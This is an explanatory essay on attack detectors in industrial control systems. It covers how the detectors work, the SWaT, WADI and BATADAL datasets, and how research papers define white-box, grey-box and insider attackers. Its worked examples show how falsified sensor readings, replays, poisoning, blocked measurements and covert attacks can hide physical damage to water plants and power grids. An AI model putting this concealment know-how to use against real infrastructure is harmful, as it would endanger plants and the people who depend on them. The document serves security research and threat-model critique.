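# White-box and insider assumptions in attacks on industrial cyberattack detectors

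## How attack detectors in industrial plants work

An industrial control system is the set of computers, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process, such as a water treatment works, a power grid or a production line. Much of this equipment is decades old and has little computing power to spare for security software. Researchers have therefore turned to detectors, which are programs that check the sensor readings and raise an alarm when the process departs from its expected behaviour. Many detectors use machine learning.

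Researchers also test detectors by attacking them, and many of these tests assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the detector's design and learned parameters. Researchers usually justify this assumption by citing a disgruntled insider, an outsider who helped build the system, or a state. How well those justifications hold depends on what a real attacker could know and access, which depends on how plants and detectors work.

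### From the sensor to the detector

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, published in 2023 by the US standards institute NIST, describes the control loops that plants run on. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller, which compares it with a target and sends a command to an actuator, such as a pump, a valve or a circuit breaker. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that runs the loop on its own. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects data from the PLCs and lets operators control the plant from one place. A server called the historian stores past readings and actuator states.

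Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, reproduce a few lines from the historian of SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore used as a research testbed. At five seconds past ten, the level sensor in the raw-water tank reads 523.867 millimetres. The reading travels over a local network to the PLC for the plant's first stage, then over a second network to SCADA, and the historian records it with the inflow, the position of the inlet valve and the state of two pumps. A second later, with the valve open and the tank filling, the level is 524.103 millimetres.

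The detector typically sits at the upper end of this path, in the same part of the network as SCADA and the historian, according to *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021). It does not measure the water directly, so it relies on data that other devices send over the network. MeriTalk's *CISA Guides OT Operators to Ease Security Costs, Complexity* reports that in February 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that many operators still use old industrial protocols without basic authentication, so an intruder can alter messages in transit.

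The effect of a falsified message depends on where the intruder alters it. A false value inserted between the sensor and the PLC reaches both the PLC and the detector. If the intruder changes the value between the PLC and SCADA, the PLC still controls the process using the true reading, but the operators and the detector receive the false one. *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated attack that comb
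ines the two, taken from BATADAL, a 2017 competition for detection algorithms. The PLC controlling two pumps received a false tank level of 0.5 metres, low enough to keep both pumps running for 60 hours. The tank filled to its limit of 6.5 metres and overflowed, while a second falsification, between the PLC and SCADA, hid the rising level.

### Model, residual, threshold

Most detectors of this kind are trained only on data from normal operation. Such data is plentiful, whereas recordings of attacks are scarce because collecting them can damage the plant. The detector's model either predicts readings or reconstructs them. A predicting model calculates the next readings from recent ones; the neural network that Jia and colleagues trained for SWaT uses the previous 12 seconds. A reconstructing model, usually an autoencoder, compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and estimates the original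 readings from them. Because it was trained only on normal data, it tends to reconstruct abnormal readings badly.

Either way the detector ends up with an expected value ŷ to set against the received value y. The difference, r = y − ŷ, is the residual. A plant has dozens of signals, so the detector has to boil their residuals down to a single score. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked a detector that averages the squares:

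ε = (r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) / n

A reading counts as suspicious if its score ε exceeds a threshold. The designers of that detector set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the scores on normal training data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) still uses that percentile to set the threshold for its autoencoder, but calculates it from normal data held back from training.

By construction, one normal reading in 200 exceeds the threshold. At one reading a second, that makes 432 a day, far too many for an operator to investigate. Detectors therefore apply the threshold over a period called the alarm window. The detector that Erba and colleagues attacked raises an alarm when the average score over the window is too high. Kravchik and colleagues use a stricter rule, which requires every residual in the window to exceed the threshold. Jia and colleagues instead use a running total, so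 a small deviation can trigger an alarm if it lasts.

In an invented example of the strict rule, a tank's level rises by 2 centimetres a minute while its inlet valve is open. The detector calculates the expected level from the flow in and out, and raises an alarm when the absolute value of the residual has been above 5 centimetres for three minutes running. After minute 3, an attacker freezes the reported level at 304 centimetres, hoping the tank will overflow.

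| Minute | Expected level (cm) | Reported level (cm) | Residual (cm) | Alarm, threshold 5 cm | Alarm, threshold 3 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 301 | 1 | no | no |
| 2 | 302 | 308 | 6 | no | no |
| 3 | 304 | 304 | 0 | no | no |
| 4 | 306 | 304 | 2 | no | no |
| 5 | 308 | 304 | 4 | no | no |
| 6 | 310 | 304 | 6 | no | no |
| 7 | 312 | 304 | 8 | no | yes |
| 8 | 314 | 304 | 10 | yes | yes |

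The jump at minute 2 is a sensor glitch, and the window keeps it from raising an alarm. A threshold of 3 centimetres would detect the attack a minute sooner, but it could also cause false alarms. If the flow meter reads slightly low every morning when demand peaks, and the residual stays at 4 centimetres for a quarter of an hour, the lower threshold would trigger a false alarm every day, while the higher one would not. After a few weeks of false alarms, the operators may well stop checking the tank.

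Real plants also change over time, which can make a detection threshold useless. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) reduced the residuals of five detectors on SWaT to a common score and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training data. About 1 per cent of later normal operation should have exceeded it, but for four of the detectors the share was between 78 and 80 per cent. For the fifth it was 1.3 per cent. One remedy is to retrain the detector on fresh data from the plant, but this also gives an attacker a chance to influence what the detector learns.

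### Rule checkers

Plants often also have a simpler safeguard, a rule checker, which tests fixed relations between sensors and actuators that engineers can derive from the plant's design. Jia and colleagues describe a set of 23 rules for SWaT that run inside the PLCs. For example, if the level in the raw-water tank is at or below 500 millimetres, the inlet valve must be open 12 seconds later. At 250 millimetres or below, both pumps that draw from the tank must be off within about 2 seconds. The checker raises an alarm when a rule is broken, without using a model or residual.

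An attacker may have to evade both a neural network detector and a rule-based one. Small changes to sensor values can shrink the network's residual, the difference between its predictions and the reported values, without breaking any rule. But reporting that a pump is on while its tank is empty breaks a rule immediately.

### What recall measures

The usual measure of a detector's success against attacks is recall, the share of attack data that it flags. With TP for the attack time steps that it flags and FN for those that it misses,

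recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Recall counts time steps, so it can be low even when the detector catches the attack. In the tank example, the attack lasts from minute 4 to minute 8 and the 5-centimetre detector flags only the last minute, so recall is 0.2, although an operator would still have heard the alarm. Some researchers use "point adjustment", which credits the detector with the whole attack once it has flagged any part, and would raise recall here to 1. Shi and colleagues avoid it, citing evidence that it inflates results, and *PhaseNet++* (2026) doesn't use it either. Recall figures from different papers may therefore measure different things.

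Recall also has to be read alongside the false alarm rate, since a detector that always reports an attack has a recall of 1. The BATADAL organisers gave half of their score for speed of detection and half for accuracy on attack and normal data together. They calculated that a detector that always reports an attack would score 0.75 out of 1, and one that never does would score 0.25. Before anyone tried to deceive it, the detector in Erba and colleagues' study had a recall of 0.60 on BATADAL data and 0.68 on data from a real testbed. It wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of normal time, or some 14 minutes a day.

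### Evasion, replay, poisoning, backdoors

Evasion means changing the data that a finished detector receives so that an attack looks normal. In the tank example, the attacker would report a level that stays close to the expected one. Researchers on industrial systems often call this concealment, and it lowers recall when it succeeds.

A replay attack is a simple form of evasion in which the attacker sends old, normal readings in place of current ones. The replays in BATADAL reuse data from the same hour one or two days earlier, when the plant was presumably operating in much the same way.

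Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data so that the resulting detector misses a later attack. This need not involve the running plant. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) point out that someone may alter stored values in the files that engineers export from data historians, or that recordings of an attack may end up in the archive labelled as normal, through malice or carelessness.

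A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted during training, that makes the detector report normal operation when a chosen signal appears. Without the signal, the detector can work correctly, so an ordinary test may not reveal the backdoor.

### SWaT, WADI and BATADAL

Few plants publish their data, and researchers lean heavily on three sources. All three appear in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, from September 2026.

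The six-stage SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) plant belongs to the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) and produces about 19 litres of filtered water a minute. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, ran it for seven days normally and four days with attacks, recording 51 sensors and actuators every second. They count 36 attacks, while SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page lists 41. In one attack, the team shut off a pump and held a level reading at 700 millimetres for 12 minutes to make the tank overflow. SUTD has released more recordings since, the latest in March 2026 according to its *Summary of available datasets*, but much current work still uses the original.

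WADI (Water Distribution) is a second SUTD testbed, which moves water through reservoirs to consumer tanks. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page lists 123 sensors and actuators, 14 days of normal operation, and 15 attacks over two days. Erba and colleagues kept 82 of these signals, while Jia and colleagues started from 121. Attacks are also harder to detect on WADI. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) attributes its lower scores there partly to three attacks that shift readings by less than the normal process noise.

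BATADAL contains simulated data for 43 variables from C-Town, a water network with seven tanks, 11 pumps and nine PLCs, modelled on a real medium-sized system. The organisers supplied a year of normal operation and two sets of seven attacks, some of them already concealed from SCADA. Erba and colleagues regenerated the attacks without this concealment so that they could add their own, so a result reported on BATADAL may come from either version.

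### Goal, knowledge, access

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, and can read or change. Security researchers are supposed to give one with every test, and the wording is worth reading closely.

Most attackers in this literature want to hide physical damage, but Jia and colleagues also consider one who provokes false alarms until the operators lose confidence in the detector. Some attackers know the detector's full design and parameters, while others know little more than that it exists. Papers that assume the same knowledge can assume completely different access. The attackers in Jia and colleagues and in Kravchik and colleagues both know everything about the neural network. The first is an insider who can tamper with the data passing between the plant's equipment and its PLCs. The second controls one or a few sensors but has no access to the protected network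 between the PLC and SCADA. The attacker in Ozbek and colleagues cannot touch live data but can corrupt the training set, adding or altering records equal to at most 10 per cent of its clean size.

The recorded attacks also have a threat model, even when papers that use them don't state it. Goh and colleagues designed each SWaT attack around the component to hit, the state of the plant at the start and the physical effect they wanted. They did not aim to deceive a learned detector. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins* reports a recall of 0.766 on SWaT, which is the share of attack time its detector flagged while the attackers were targeting the physical process. This figure doesn't measure recall against an attacker who knew the threshold or had spent a month editing the historian.

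## What "white box" means and what each degree of knowledge is worth

Researchers who call an attacker "white-box" do not all mean that the attacker knows the same things about the detector. For example, an attacker may know that the tank detector raises its alarm when the level differs from its prediction by 5 centimetres, but still have to work out what level it predicts.

### Four things to know about a detector

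Many researchers start from a list in *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, or from a close relative of it. The list has four items:

- the training data, D;
- the features, X, which are the inputs that the model receives;
- the learning algorithm, f, including the quantity that it minimises during training;
- the learned parameters, w, along with the hyperparameters, which are settings that the designer chooses beforehand, such as the number of layers in a network.

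The tank detector's features are the level and the flows in and out. Its training data might be a few weeks of normal readings. Its algorithm fits a simple balance of inflow against outflow, and the main parameter is how many centimetres the level rises for each cubic metre that enters.

Each item saves the attacker different guesswork. An attacker who knows the features knows which signals have to look right. One who falsifies the level without knowing that the detector also reads the inflow will probably leave the two in conflict. With the training data, or data like it, the attacker can train a substitute detector and test false readings on it. Knowing the algorithm brings the substitute closer to the original. With the learned parameters as well, the attacker has an exact copy and can calculate the residual for any false reading before sending it.

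In *Wild Patterns*, a white-box attacker knows the target model's training data, features, learning algorithm and parameters. A grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm but not the training data or parameters, and so has to collect similar data and build a substitute model. A black-box attacker has no substantial knowledge of any of the four, but still knows something. For example, anyone who attacks a detector at a waterworks can guess that it reads levels, flows and pump states, and that its designers trained it on records of normal operation.

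Official definitions are inconsistent too. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, first defines white-box knowledge as full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters. Its example of a grey-box attacker is one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. A few pages later, the part on evasion requires only full knowledge of the architecture and parameters, so the same attacker would count as white-box. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers describe attackers' knowledge, criticizes earlier reviews for hardly going beyond the labels "white-box" and "black-box". Its own definition also includes the training code and the computing resources available to the attacker.

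The four-item list was designed for classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Most industrial detectors learn from normal data alone, and they have a threshold and an alarm window that the list does not mention, so researchers have to decide where these belong. *Baiting AI* (2026), on attacks against detectors in factories, is unusually precise about this. Its grey-box attacker knows the family of neural network and how the data is usually prepared, such as the window length, but not the weights, the training data or the thresholds. The attacker also has normal data from a related but not identical process, and knows from a sister production line what types of signal the plant uses and how often it samples them, but does not know the control program or the safety interlocks. Another researcher could use this detail to test the same attacker, which the word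 "grey-box" alone would not allow.

### Reading sensors and changing them

Erba and colleagues group the four items into knowledge of the data (the training data and the features) and knowledge of the defence (the algorithm and the parameters). Knowledge of the data amounts to access, since it covers which sensors the attacker can read, which they can change, and how much of the plant's normal traffic they have recorded. The split is useful because access and knowledge of the detector can vary independently. For example, an attacker may know the exact threshold but control only one pumping station, or control the whole network without ever having seen the detector.

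The attack settings limit which signals an attacker can read separately from which ones the attacker can change. An unconstrained attacker can read and change every signal, for example after taking over the SCADA system. A partially constrained attacker can read everything that SCADA receives, perhaps through a tap on the line, but can falsify only the signals from one substation. A fully constrained attacker can read and falsify only the signals from one substation. In a fourth setting, the attacker can reach every signal but has recorded only a limited amount of normal data.

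Both limits matter because the detector checks signals against each other. An attacker who can change the level reading but cannot see the inflow does not know which level would match it. One who can see the inflow but cannot change it needs a false level that agrees with the true flow, and if the tank is overflowing there may not be one. Such limits are realistic for a water network, where a pumping station can be kilometres from the reservoir it fills.

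How well an attacker can hide also depends on which sensors they can change, not just how many. Erba and colleagues choose the sensors in two ways. In the best case for the attacker, they pick the ones that help most with concealment. In the other, the attacker gets only the sensors wired to one PLC, which is closer to what an intruder would find after breaking into a substation.

Neither limit restricts how far a reading may move. In image research, attackers usually have to make changes too small for a person to notice. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, explain why that restriction matters less in a plant. A person can tell at once what a picture shows, but whether a flow reading is plausible depends on the state of the rest of the plant. They too count compromised sensors, and an attacker must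 control a sensor completely to alter even one of its values.

Erba and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the detector's exact model, internal variables (including its current estimate of the plant's state) and thresholds. Their black-box attacker knows only the general type of detector about the defence. The paper's description of this knowledge varies slightly. In one passage the attacker knows only that the detector uses deep learning, and in another that it works by reconstructing readings, which is a useful hint about what the false data should look like.

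### Why the black-box attacker gets no trial queries

In most research on machine learning, a black-box attacker learns about the model by querying it. The attacker in *Wild Patterns* sends inputs to the model, sees which label or confidence score comes back, and adjusts the next input accordingly. NIST classes query access as a capability rather than as knowledge, and gives the example of a model that a cloud company offers as a service, which customers use by sending queries.

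Erba and colleagues rule out querying a plant's detector because a query could raise the alarm. To find a threshold by trial, the attacker has to cross it. The alarm window may allow a short crossing, but an attacker who does not know the window cannot rely on that. The attacker would also have difficulty seeing the result, because the alarm appears in the control room. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about detectors that inspect network traffic, which are internal systems that outsiders cannot reach or query.

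Erba and colleagues' black-box attacker has only recordings of normal operation and gets no feedback. Their white-box attacker in effect has a private copy of the detector and can test false readings on it undetected, as many as the time between two samples allows. The gap between the two attackers therefore reflects the ability to test readings in advance as well as knowledge of the parameters.

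Other researchers give the attacker some feedback. The grey-box attacker in *Baiting AI* can see whether the alarm is on, but only through a noisy signal and at most once a second. Jia and colleagues let their insider see whether data pass or fail the plant's rule checkers, and call this a black-box setting. On a running plant every failure would trigger an alarm, so the assumption makes most sense for someone who can test data against a copy of the checkers. By contrast, the grey-box attacker in Ozbek and colleagues can corrupt only the training data. This attacker knows the features and the general procedure for building the detector but gets no feedback from the finished system.

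### Knowledge of the plant

Control engineers had drawn up a different list before machine-learning detectors became common in this field. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) considers a detector that calculates its expected readings from the equations of the process. The attacker may know the plant (how the process responds to commands), the controller (how it turns readings into commands) and the detector. The paper separates this knowledge from two kinds of access. Disclosure resources are the signals the attacker can read, and disruption resources are the signals or equipment the attacker can interfere with.

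They then ask what different attacks need:

| Attack | Knowledge needed in advance | Reads | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | none | nothing | blocks some signals |
| Replay | none | the signals to be replayed | the same signals |
| Bias injection (a constant false offset) | part of the model | nothing | some signals |
| Zero-dynamics | the plant, exactly | nothing | actuator commands |
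| Covert | plant, controller and detector | all sensors and actuators | all sensors and actuators |

A replay attack needs none of the three kinds of knowledge, because the attacker sends back readings that the plant produced earlier. A covert attack needs all three. The attacker alters the commands to the actuators and removes the effects of the change from the sensor readings, so the controller and the detector receive readings that match normal operation.

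A zero-dynamics attack requires exact equations for the plant but no information about the detector. It uses patterns of commands, possible only in some plants, that change the process while their effects cancel out at every sensor. The readings stay as they were, so they can't reveal the attack to any detector that relies on them, whatever its design. In some plants the hidden disturbance dies away by itself, while in others it grows until the plant leaves its safe range. The cancellation may be imperfect at the start, which can expose the attack.

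"None" in the replay row assumes that the attacker can replay every sensor. Earlier research had established when such a replay stays hidden. If the attacker can replay only some sensors, the old readings may contradict the live ones, and avoiding this can take knowledge of the plant. In an experiment on a laboratory process with four connected tanks, Teixeira and colleagues had to choose a physical interference that disturbed only the replayed sensors, which required knowing how the system was put together. Erba and colleagues later found the same weakness in replays against a learned detector.

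The four-item list leaves out knowledge of the plant. Under it, an engineer who has run a waterworks for twenty years but never seen its detector counts as a black-box attacker, or at best a grey-box one, while a contractor who trained the detector's network from a data file counts as a white-box attacker even without knowing anything about how the plant is laid out.

### One label, several attackers

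Some researchers, such as Zizzo and colleagues, give the white-box attacker knowledge of the plant's physical dynamics as well as the detector. Their detector predicts each reading from earlier ones, so a false value sent now becomes part of the history behind the next prediction, and the attacker cannot take it back. An attacker who knows how the plant will evolve can plan a whole sequence of false values. Without that knowledge, the attacker can only make the current residual as small as possible and hope that this does not lead to detection later.

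To simulate such foresight, Zizzo and colleagues used a recording from the SWaT testbed as the attacker's forecast and gave the detector a copy with random sensor noise added, so the attacker foresees everything except the noise. They call an accurate model of the plant "a significant requirement" but one the field accepts, and note that some earlier work gave the attacker all the data without any noise. Under the same white-box heading, they also describe a second attack that needs much less knowledge. It uses only the detector's predictions and requires neither the model of the plant nor the rule that turns residuals into alarms.

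Jia and colleagues assume an insider with white-box knowledge of one defence and black-box knowledge of another on the same plant. The insider knows everything about the neural network, but knows only that the rule checkers exist, what data they receive and whether the data pass. Jia and colleagues deliberately chose this setting, which is harder for the attacker, and expect that an attacker who knew the rules could do more.

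The definition can also change within one line of research. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, study attackers who poison a detector that the operator retrains on fresh data. Their white-box attacker knows the learned weights, the detection algorithm, the hyperparameters and the retraining schedule. In the follow-up with Biggio, Kravchik and colleagues define white box as full knowledge of the detector, and give learned parameters and retraining frequency as examples. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) extend that work in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, where full knowledge means knowing the learning algorithm and the hyperparameters. The definition no longer includes the learned parameters, and the retraining schedule is now a separate assumption.

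This may just be loose wording. One of the two attacks in the 2022 paper still takes the trained model's weights as an input, so the attacker needs them or a good substitute. An attacker who has the algorithm, the hyperparameters and the plant's past readings could train a substitute, but its weights would differ from the original's because training usually starts from random numbers. Someone who stole the design documents would meet the 2022 definition, but the earlier definitions also require a copy of the running detector.

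In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025), the threat model does not match the method. The threat model describes an attacker who knows the dynamics of the SWaT plant and its control inputs and outputs, but it does not mention knowledge of the detector. The researchers write that their method for generating deceptive samples needs complete knowledge of the target model's design and parameters. They applied it to a neural network they had trained themselves, then added the resulting 112,480 samples to normal data and trained other detectors, all built from decision trees, on the mixture to improve detection. Because they already had full knowledge of their own network, their results provide little evidence about what an attacker could learn about a detector that somebody else runs.

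*Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) has one of the broadest definitions. It also includes the model's predictions and its gradients during training, which show how each parameter would have to change to reduce the error. According to its survey of earlier work on detectors for this kind of data, most evasion studies use a white-box setting. Because definitions vary so much, that count doesn't show how much the attackers in those studies knew.

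### Three sensors and a wrong weight

The cost of a gap in the attacker's knowledge is easiest to see when the detector's model is small enough to write down. In an invented example, three noise-free sensors read a single quantity x, the level of a tank. The first two report x, and the third uses a different scale and reports 2x. The weights are H = (1, 1, 2). The detector receives three readings z and finds the level x̂ that fits them best by least squares:

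x̂ = (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃) / 6

The 6 is the sum of the squared weights. The residual is again the difference r = z − Hx̂, with one value per sensor. The detector raises an alarm when the residual's length (or norm), √(r₁² + r₂² + r₃²), exceeds 0.5.

At a true level of 10, the sensors report 10, 10 and 20. An attacker who knows H and wants to make the level appear 1 higher sends 11, 11 and 22. A tank with a level of 11 would produce these readings, so the residual is 0. The residual would also be 0 for a false shift of 5 or 50, so only another check, such as comparing the level with the tank's height, could expose the attack.

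Now suppose the attacker believes that the weights are (1, 1, 1.6). The same shift of size 1 then looks like this:

| Sensor | True reading | Attacker sends | Detector expects | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10.87 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 10.87 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 20 | 21.6 | 21.73 | −0.13 |

The norm of the residual is about 0.23, below the threshold. But it grows in proportion to the shift, so the attack stays hidden only up to a size of 0.5 / 0.23, or about 2.2. If the attacker halves the error by estimating the third weight as 1.8, the limit doubles to about 4.3.

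Only errors in the proportions between the weights leave a residual. An attacker who believes the weights are (2, 2, 4) has all three wrong but leaves no residual, because the false readings are still consistent with one another. The level moves twice as far as the attacker intended.

The attacker with the weight of 1.6 may not realise that there is a limit, because the added shift fits perfectly at any size in their own calculations. Access to all three sensors would help, since the readings of 10, 10 and 20 immediately give the right proportions. Working out the proportions would take much longer in a real plant, with noise and dozens of signals, but learning from readings in this way is why an attacker with plenty of recordings can manage with little inside knowledge.

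Having access to fewer sensors also limits the attacker, and in this small example it limits them more than having the wrong weight does. An attacker who knows H exactly but can alter only the first and third sensors cannot move the detector's estimate by more than about 0.46 without triggering an alarm. An attacker with the wrong weight who can alter all three sensors can move it by about 1.9.

### Limited knowledge on a power grid

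Pan, Teixeira and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in *Data Attacks on Power System State Estimation* (2017), using a standard 14-node test model of a power grid. A grid's control centre collects more measurements of power flow than it needs, finds the network state that best fits them, and treats a large residual as a sign of bad data. This is least squares, as in the tank example, but H is larger and depends on the network's layout, the positions of the meters and the electrical properties of the lines.

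The attacker knows the layout and the meters but has to estimate the lines' properties, which depend on details such as exact length and conductor type. The estimates are off by up to 10, 20 or 30 per cent. To falsify one particular measurement consistently, the attacker has to interfere with 11 measurements in all.

Real measurements are noisy, so there is no sharp limit like the 2.2 above. Pan and colleagues set the detector to raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. An attacker with the true H leaves that rate unchanged, however large the attack. With a wrong H, the chance of detection rises with the size of the attack, and it rises faster when the error in H is larger. The chance depends on the squared norm of the residual that the attack adds, measured in units of the noise. Doubling the attack quadruples this squared norm. An error in the attacker's model therefore still limits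 the size of the attack, but the limit now depends on how much risk of detection the attacker will accept.

They also compared poor knowledge with poor access, and the result was the opposite of the tank example. For the same risk of detection, an attacker who knew the grid exactly but could falsify only 10 of the 11 measurements distorted the estimated loads more than one who could falsify all 11 but had errors of up to 20 per cent in the line data. Whether knowledge or access helps an attacker more depends on how large the errors are and how many unfalsified measurements remain to contradict the false ones.

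A well-informed attacker can distort a grid's load estimates with very little access. With full knowledge, one false measurement and a 10 per cent chance of detection, the attacker could shift the estimates by about 3.5 megawatts, taking the errors at all nodes together. With three false measurements, the shift was about 5.9 megawatts. Pan and colleagues conclude that operators should protect the grid model in the SCADA database, and suggest that operators could also use a false model to mislead intruders.

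Most of the studies above use neural networks as detectors, and the residuals of these networks do not necessarily grow in proportion to the attack, so the figures for the grid do not apply to them. The same mechanism probably still applies, because false readings that fit an inaccurate copy of a model will usually fit the original less well.

*Cyber Risk Analysis of Combined Data Attacks Against Power System State Estimation* (Pan, Teixeira and colleagues, 2017) proves an exception to the cap for attackers who can block measurements as well as falsify them. In the tank example, an attacker who blocks the first two sensors can send any value from the third undetected, because the detector calculates a level from that value and has no other reading to check it against. The wrong weight of 1.6 then affects how far the calculated level moves, but not whether the attack stays hidden. On the 14-node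 grid, the equivalent attack falsifies one measurement and blocks the other ten. It remained hidden in simulations with errors of up to 20 per cent in the line data. If blocking a measurement takes half as much effort as falsifying it, the attack also takes less effort, at 6 units instead of 11.

The proof assumes that the control centre's software keeps running on whatever data remain. Pan and colleagues consider this reasonable because missing data and failed equipment are common in large SCADA systems. An operator who investigates whenever ten related measurements disappear together could notice this attack without relying on a residual.

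## What makes an attacker an insider

A threat model can specify an attacker's knowledge and access without identifying who might have them. Researchers often call such an attacker an "insider", which may mean someone the operator trusts with access to the plant, someone who knows how the detector works, or both.

### Trust and access

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources". Its examples include employees, contractors, vendors, repair staff and people who develop the organisation's products. A retired engineer who remembers how the plant works would still count. An older CISA page, *Insider Threat Mitigation*, archived in January 2021, quotes the US National Insider Threat Task Force's stricter definition, which covers only people with authorised access.

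NIST's online glossary gives several definitions of *insider*, none of which mentions knowledge. The definition from the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* covers only people inside the security perimeter who use their authorisation in a way the operator did not approve, which excludes honest employees. Another, from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, covers anyone with authorised access.

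CISA's wording suits an operator listing people to worry about, but it suits an attack on a detector less well, because someone who remembers the detector's design poses a different problem from someone who can change a sensor reading. For such attacks, it is better to define an insider by trust and access alone, as a person whom the operator has trusted with access to the plant, its systems or its data. An attacker who uses access the operator gave them is an insider, and one who uses another person's access or breaks in is an outsider, regardless of how much either knows about the detector.

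### The white-box insider

*Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reviews attacks on machine learning in power grids. It says that the white-box attacker "is usually the malicious insider", who can eavesdrop on network traffic and hack into databases. These are strange abilities to single out in an insider, since someone with a database account doesn't need to hack into it. These abilities also don't explain how the attacker gets the detector's weights, unless the weights are stored in the database or sent over the network. Zhang and colleagues accept that the white-box assumption may not always be practical, and note that operators often keep the weights secret.

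They also observe that most studies assume an attacker with complete information about the power system and the model's inputs. They cite 11 such studies and four that limit the attacker. An experienced grid engineer could have most of that information without knowing the model's weights.

Jia and colleagues also call their white-box attacker an insider, but it is hard to think of a job that would give someone access to sensor data and full knowledge of the neural network while leaving them ignorant of the rules. The rules run in the PLCs, so a technician who works on the connections between sensors and PLCs is more likely to know the rules than the weights of a network on the SCADA side. The data scientist who trained the network knows the weights, but has no obvious reason to be near the wiring. Being an insider implies neither the access nor the knowledge of the network, which Jia and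 colleagues justify as standard assumptions, the first in research on industrial attacks and the second in research on neural networks.

Other definitions tie knowledge to access without mentioning insiders. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's architecture and can reach the training data or the model to manipulate training. Someone who stole a perfect copy of a finished detector would arguably not qualify, because the copy gives no influence over how the operator trains the original.

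### An insider who reads the historian

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Data-Driven Invariant Checkers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Maiti, Yoong and colleagues, 2023) assumes a very different insider, who can read the historian's logs but "needs no access to any of the defence mechanisms". The paper describes this person as honest but curious, wanting to find out how well the defences hold up. It also allows for an insider who passes the logs to somebody else, and for an intruder who breaks into the historian.

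The target was a rule checker for the SWaT testbed. A program had extracted the checker's rules from old logs by turning each record into simple statements, such as "this pump is on", and looking for statements that regularly occur together. Such a program can learn only from what the logs contain, and anyone with the same logs can find what is missing. For example, in four of the five sets of SWaT logs that Maiti and colleagues examined, one of the two raw-water pumps never ran.

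They tested the checker on a log of about 90,000 records. Its accuracy, the share of records it classified correctly, was 0.978, and its recall was 0.944. They then edited the log in five ways. One edit changed the states of the two raw-water pumps, which the plant's design allows to alternate. The checker flagged 55,566 of the 55,887 normal records. Accuracy fell to 0.382, while recall rose to 1 because the checker flagged almost everything. Rule checkers that Maiti and colleagues derived from the plant's design raised no alarm.

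The other four edits were meant to get past the checker. Recall fell to 0.878 at worst, but it also covered about 34,000 records of ordinary attacks already in the log, most of which the checker still detected. The published counts suggest that each edit was added to a log that still held the earlier ones. If so, the checker missed 303 of the 306 new attack records in one test, 988 of 1,001 in another and 597 of 601 in a third. The remaining test is harder to interpret, because Maiti and colleagues describe its false readings as normal but count them as attacks.

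An insider who can only read logs may therefore be able to evade a checker of this kind almost completely. But the attacker in these tests knew more than the threat model implies. The method includes working out what the rules are based on and testing the edited data before attacking the plant, so the attacker needs a copy of the checker or a good imitation. Maiti and colleagues also used knowledge of how SWaT runs and checked one set of false readings with a plant engineer. They write that the method would extend to other plants that disclose plenty of historian data and "some information" about the checker. Because they edited stored logs, the results don't show that someone who can read the historian could put the same values into live signals.

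### Hospital staff and the missing model

Hospitals have a similar problem with staff who read records they shouldn't. They let staff open records freely, because emergency care can't wait for permission, and search the access logs for improper use afterwards. *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on detectors that search such logs, using a year of data from a major hospital. The attacker opens one record improperly and opens others to hide it.

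*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a critique of evasion research, objects to a threat model in which the attacker is a nurse or doctor with white-box access to the detector, and questions how such a person would obtain the model. The hospital's IT staff would presumably run it, and a nurse who asked for access would attract attention, as would the many queries needed to work out how it behaves. IT staff could get the model, but they could also bypass the detector, so they would have little use for evasion.

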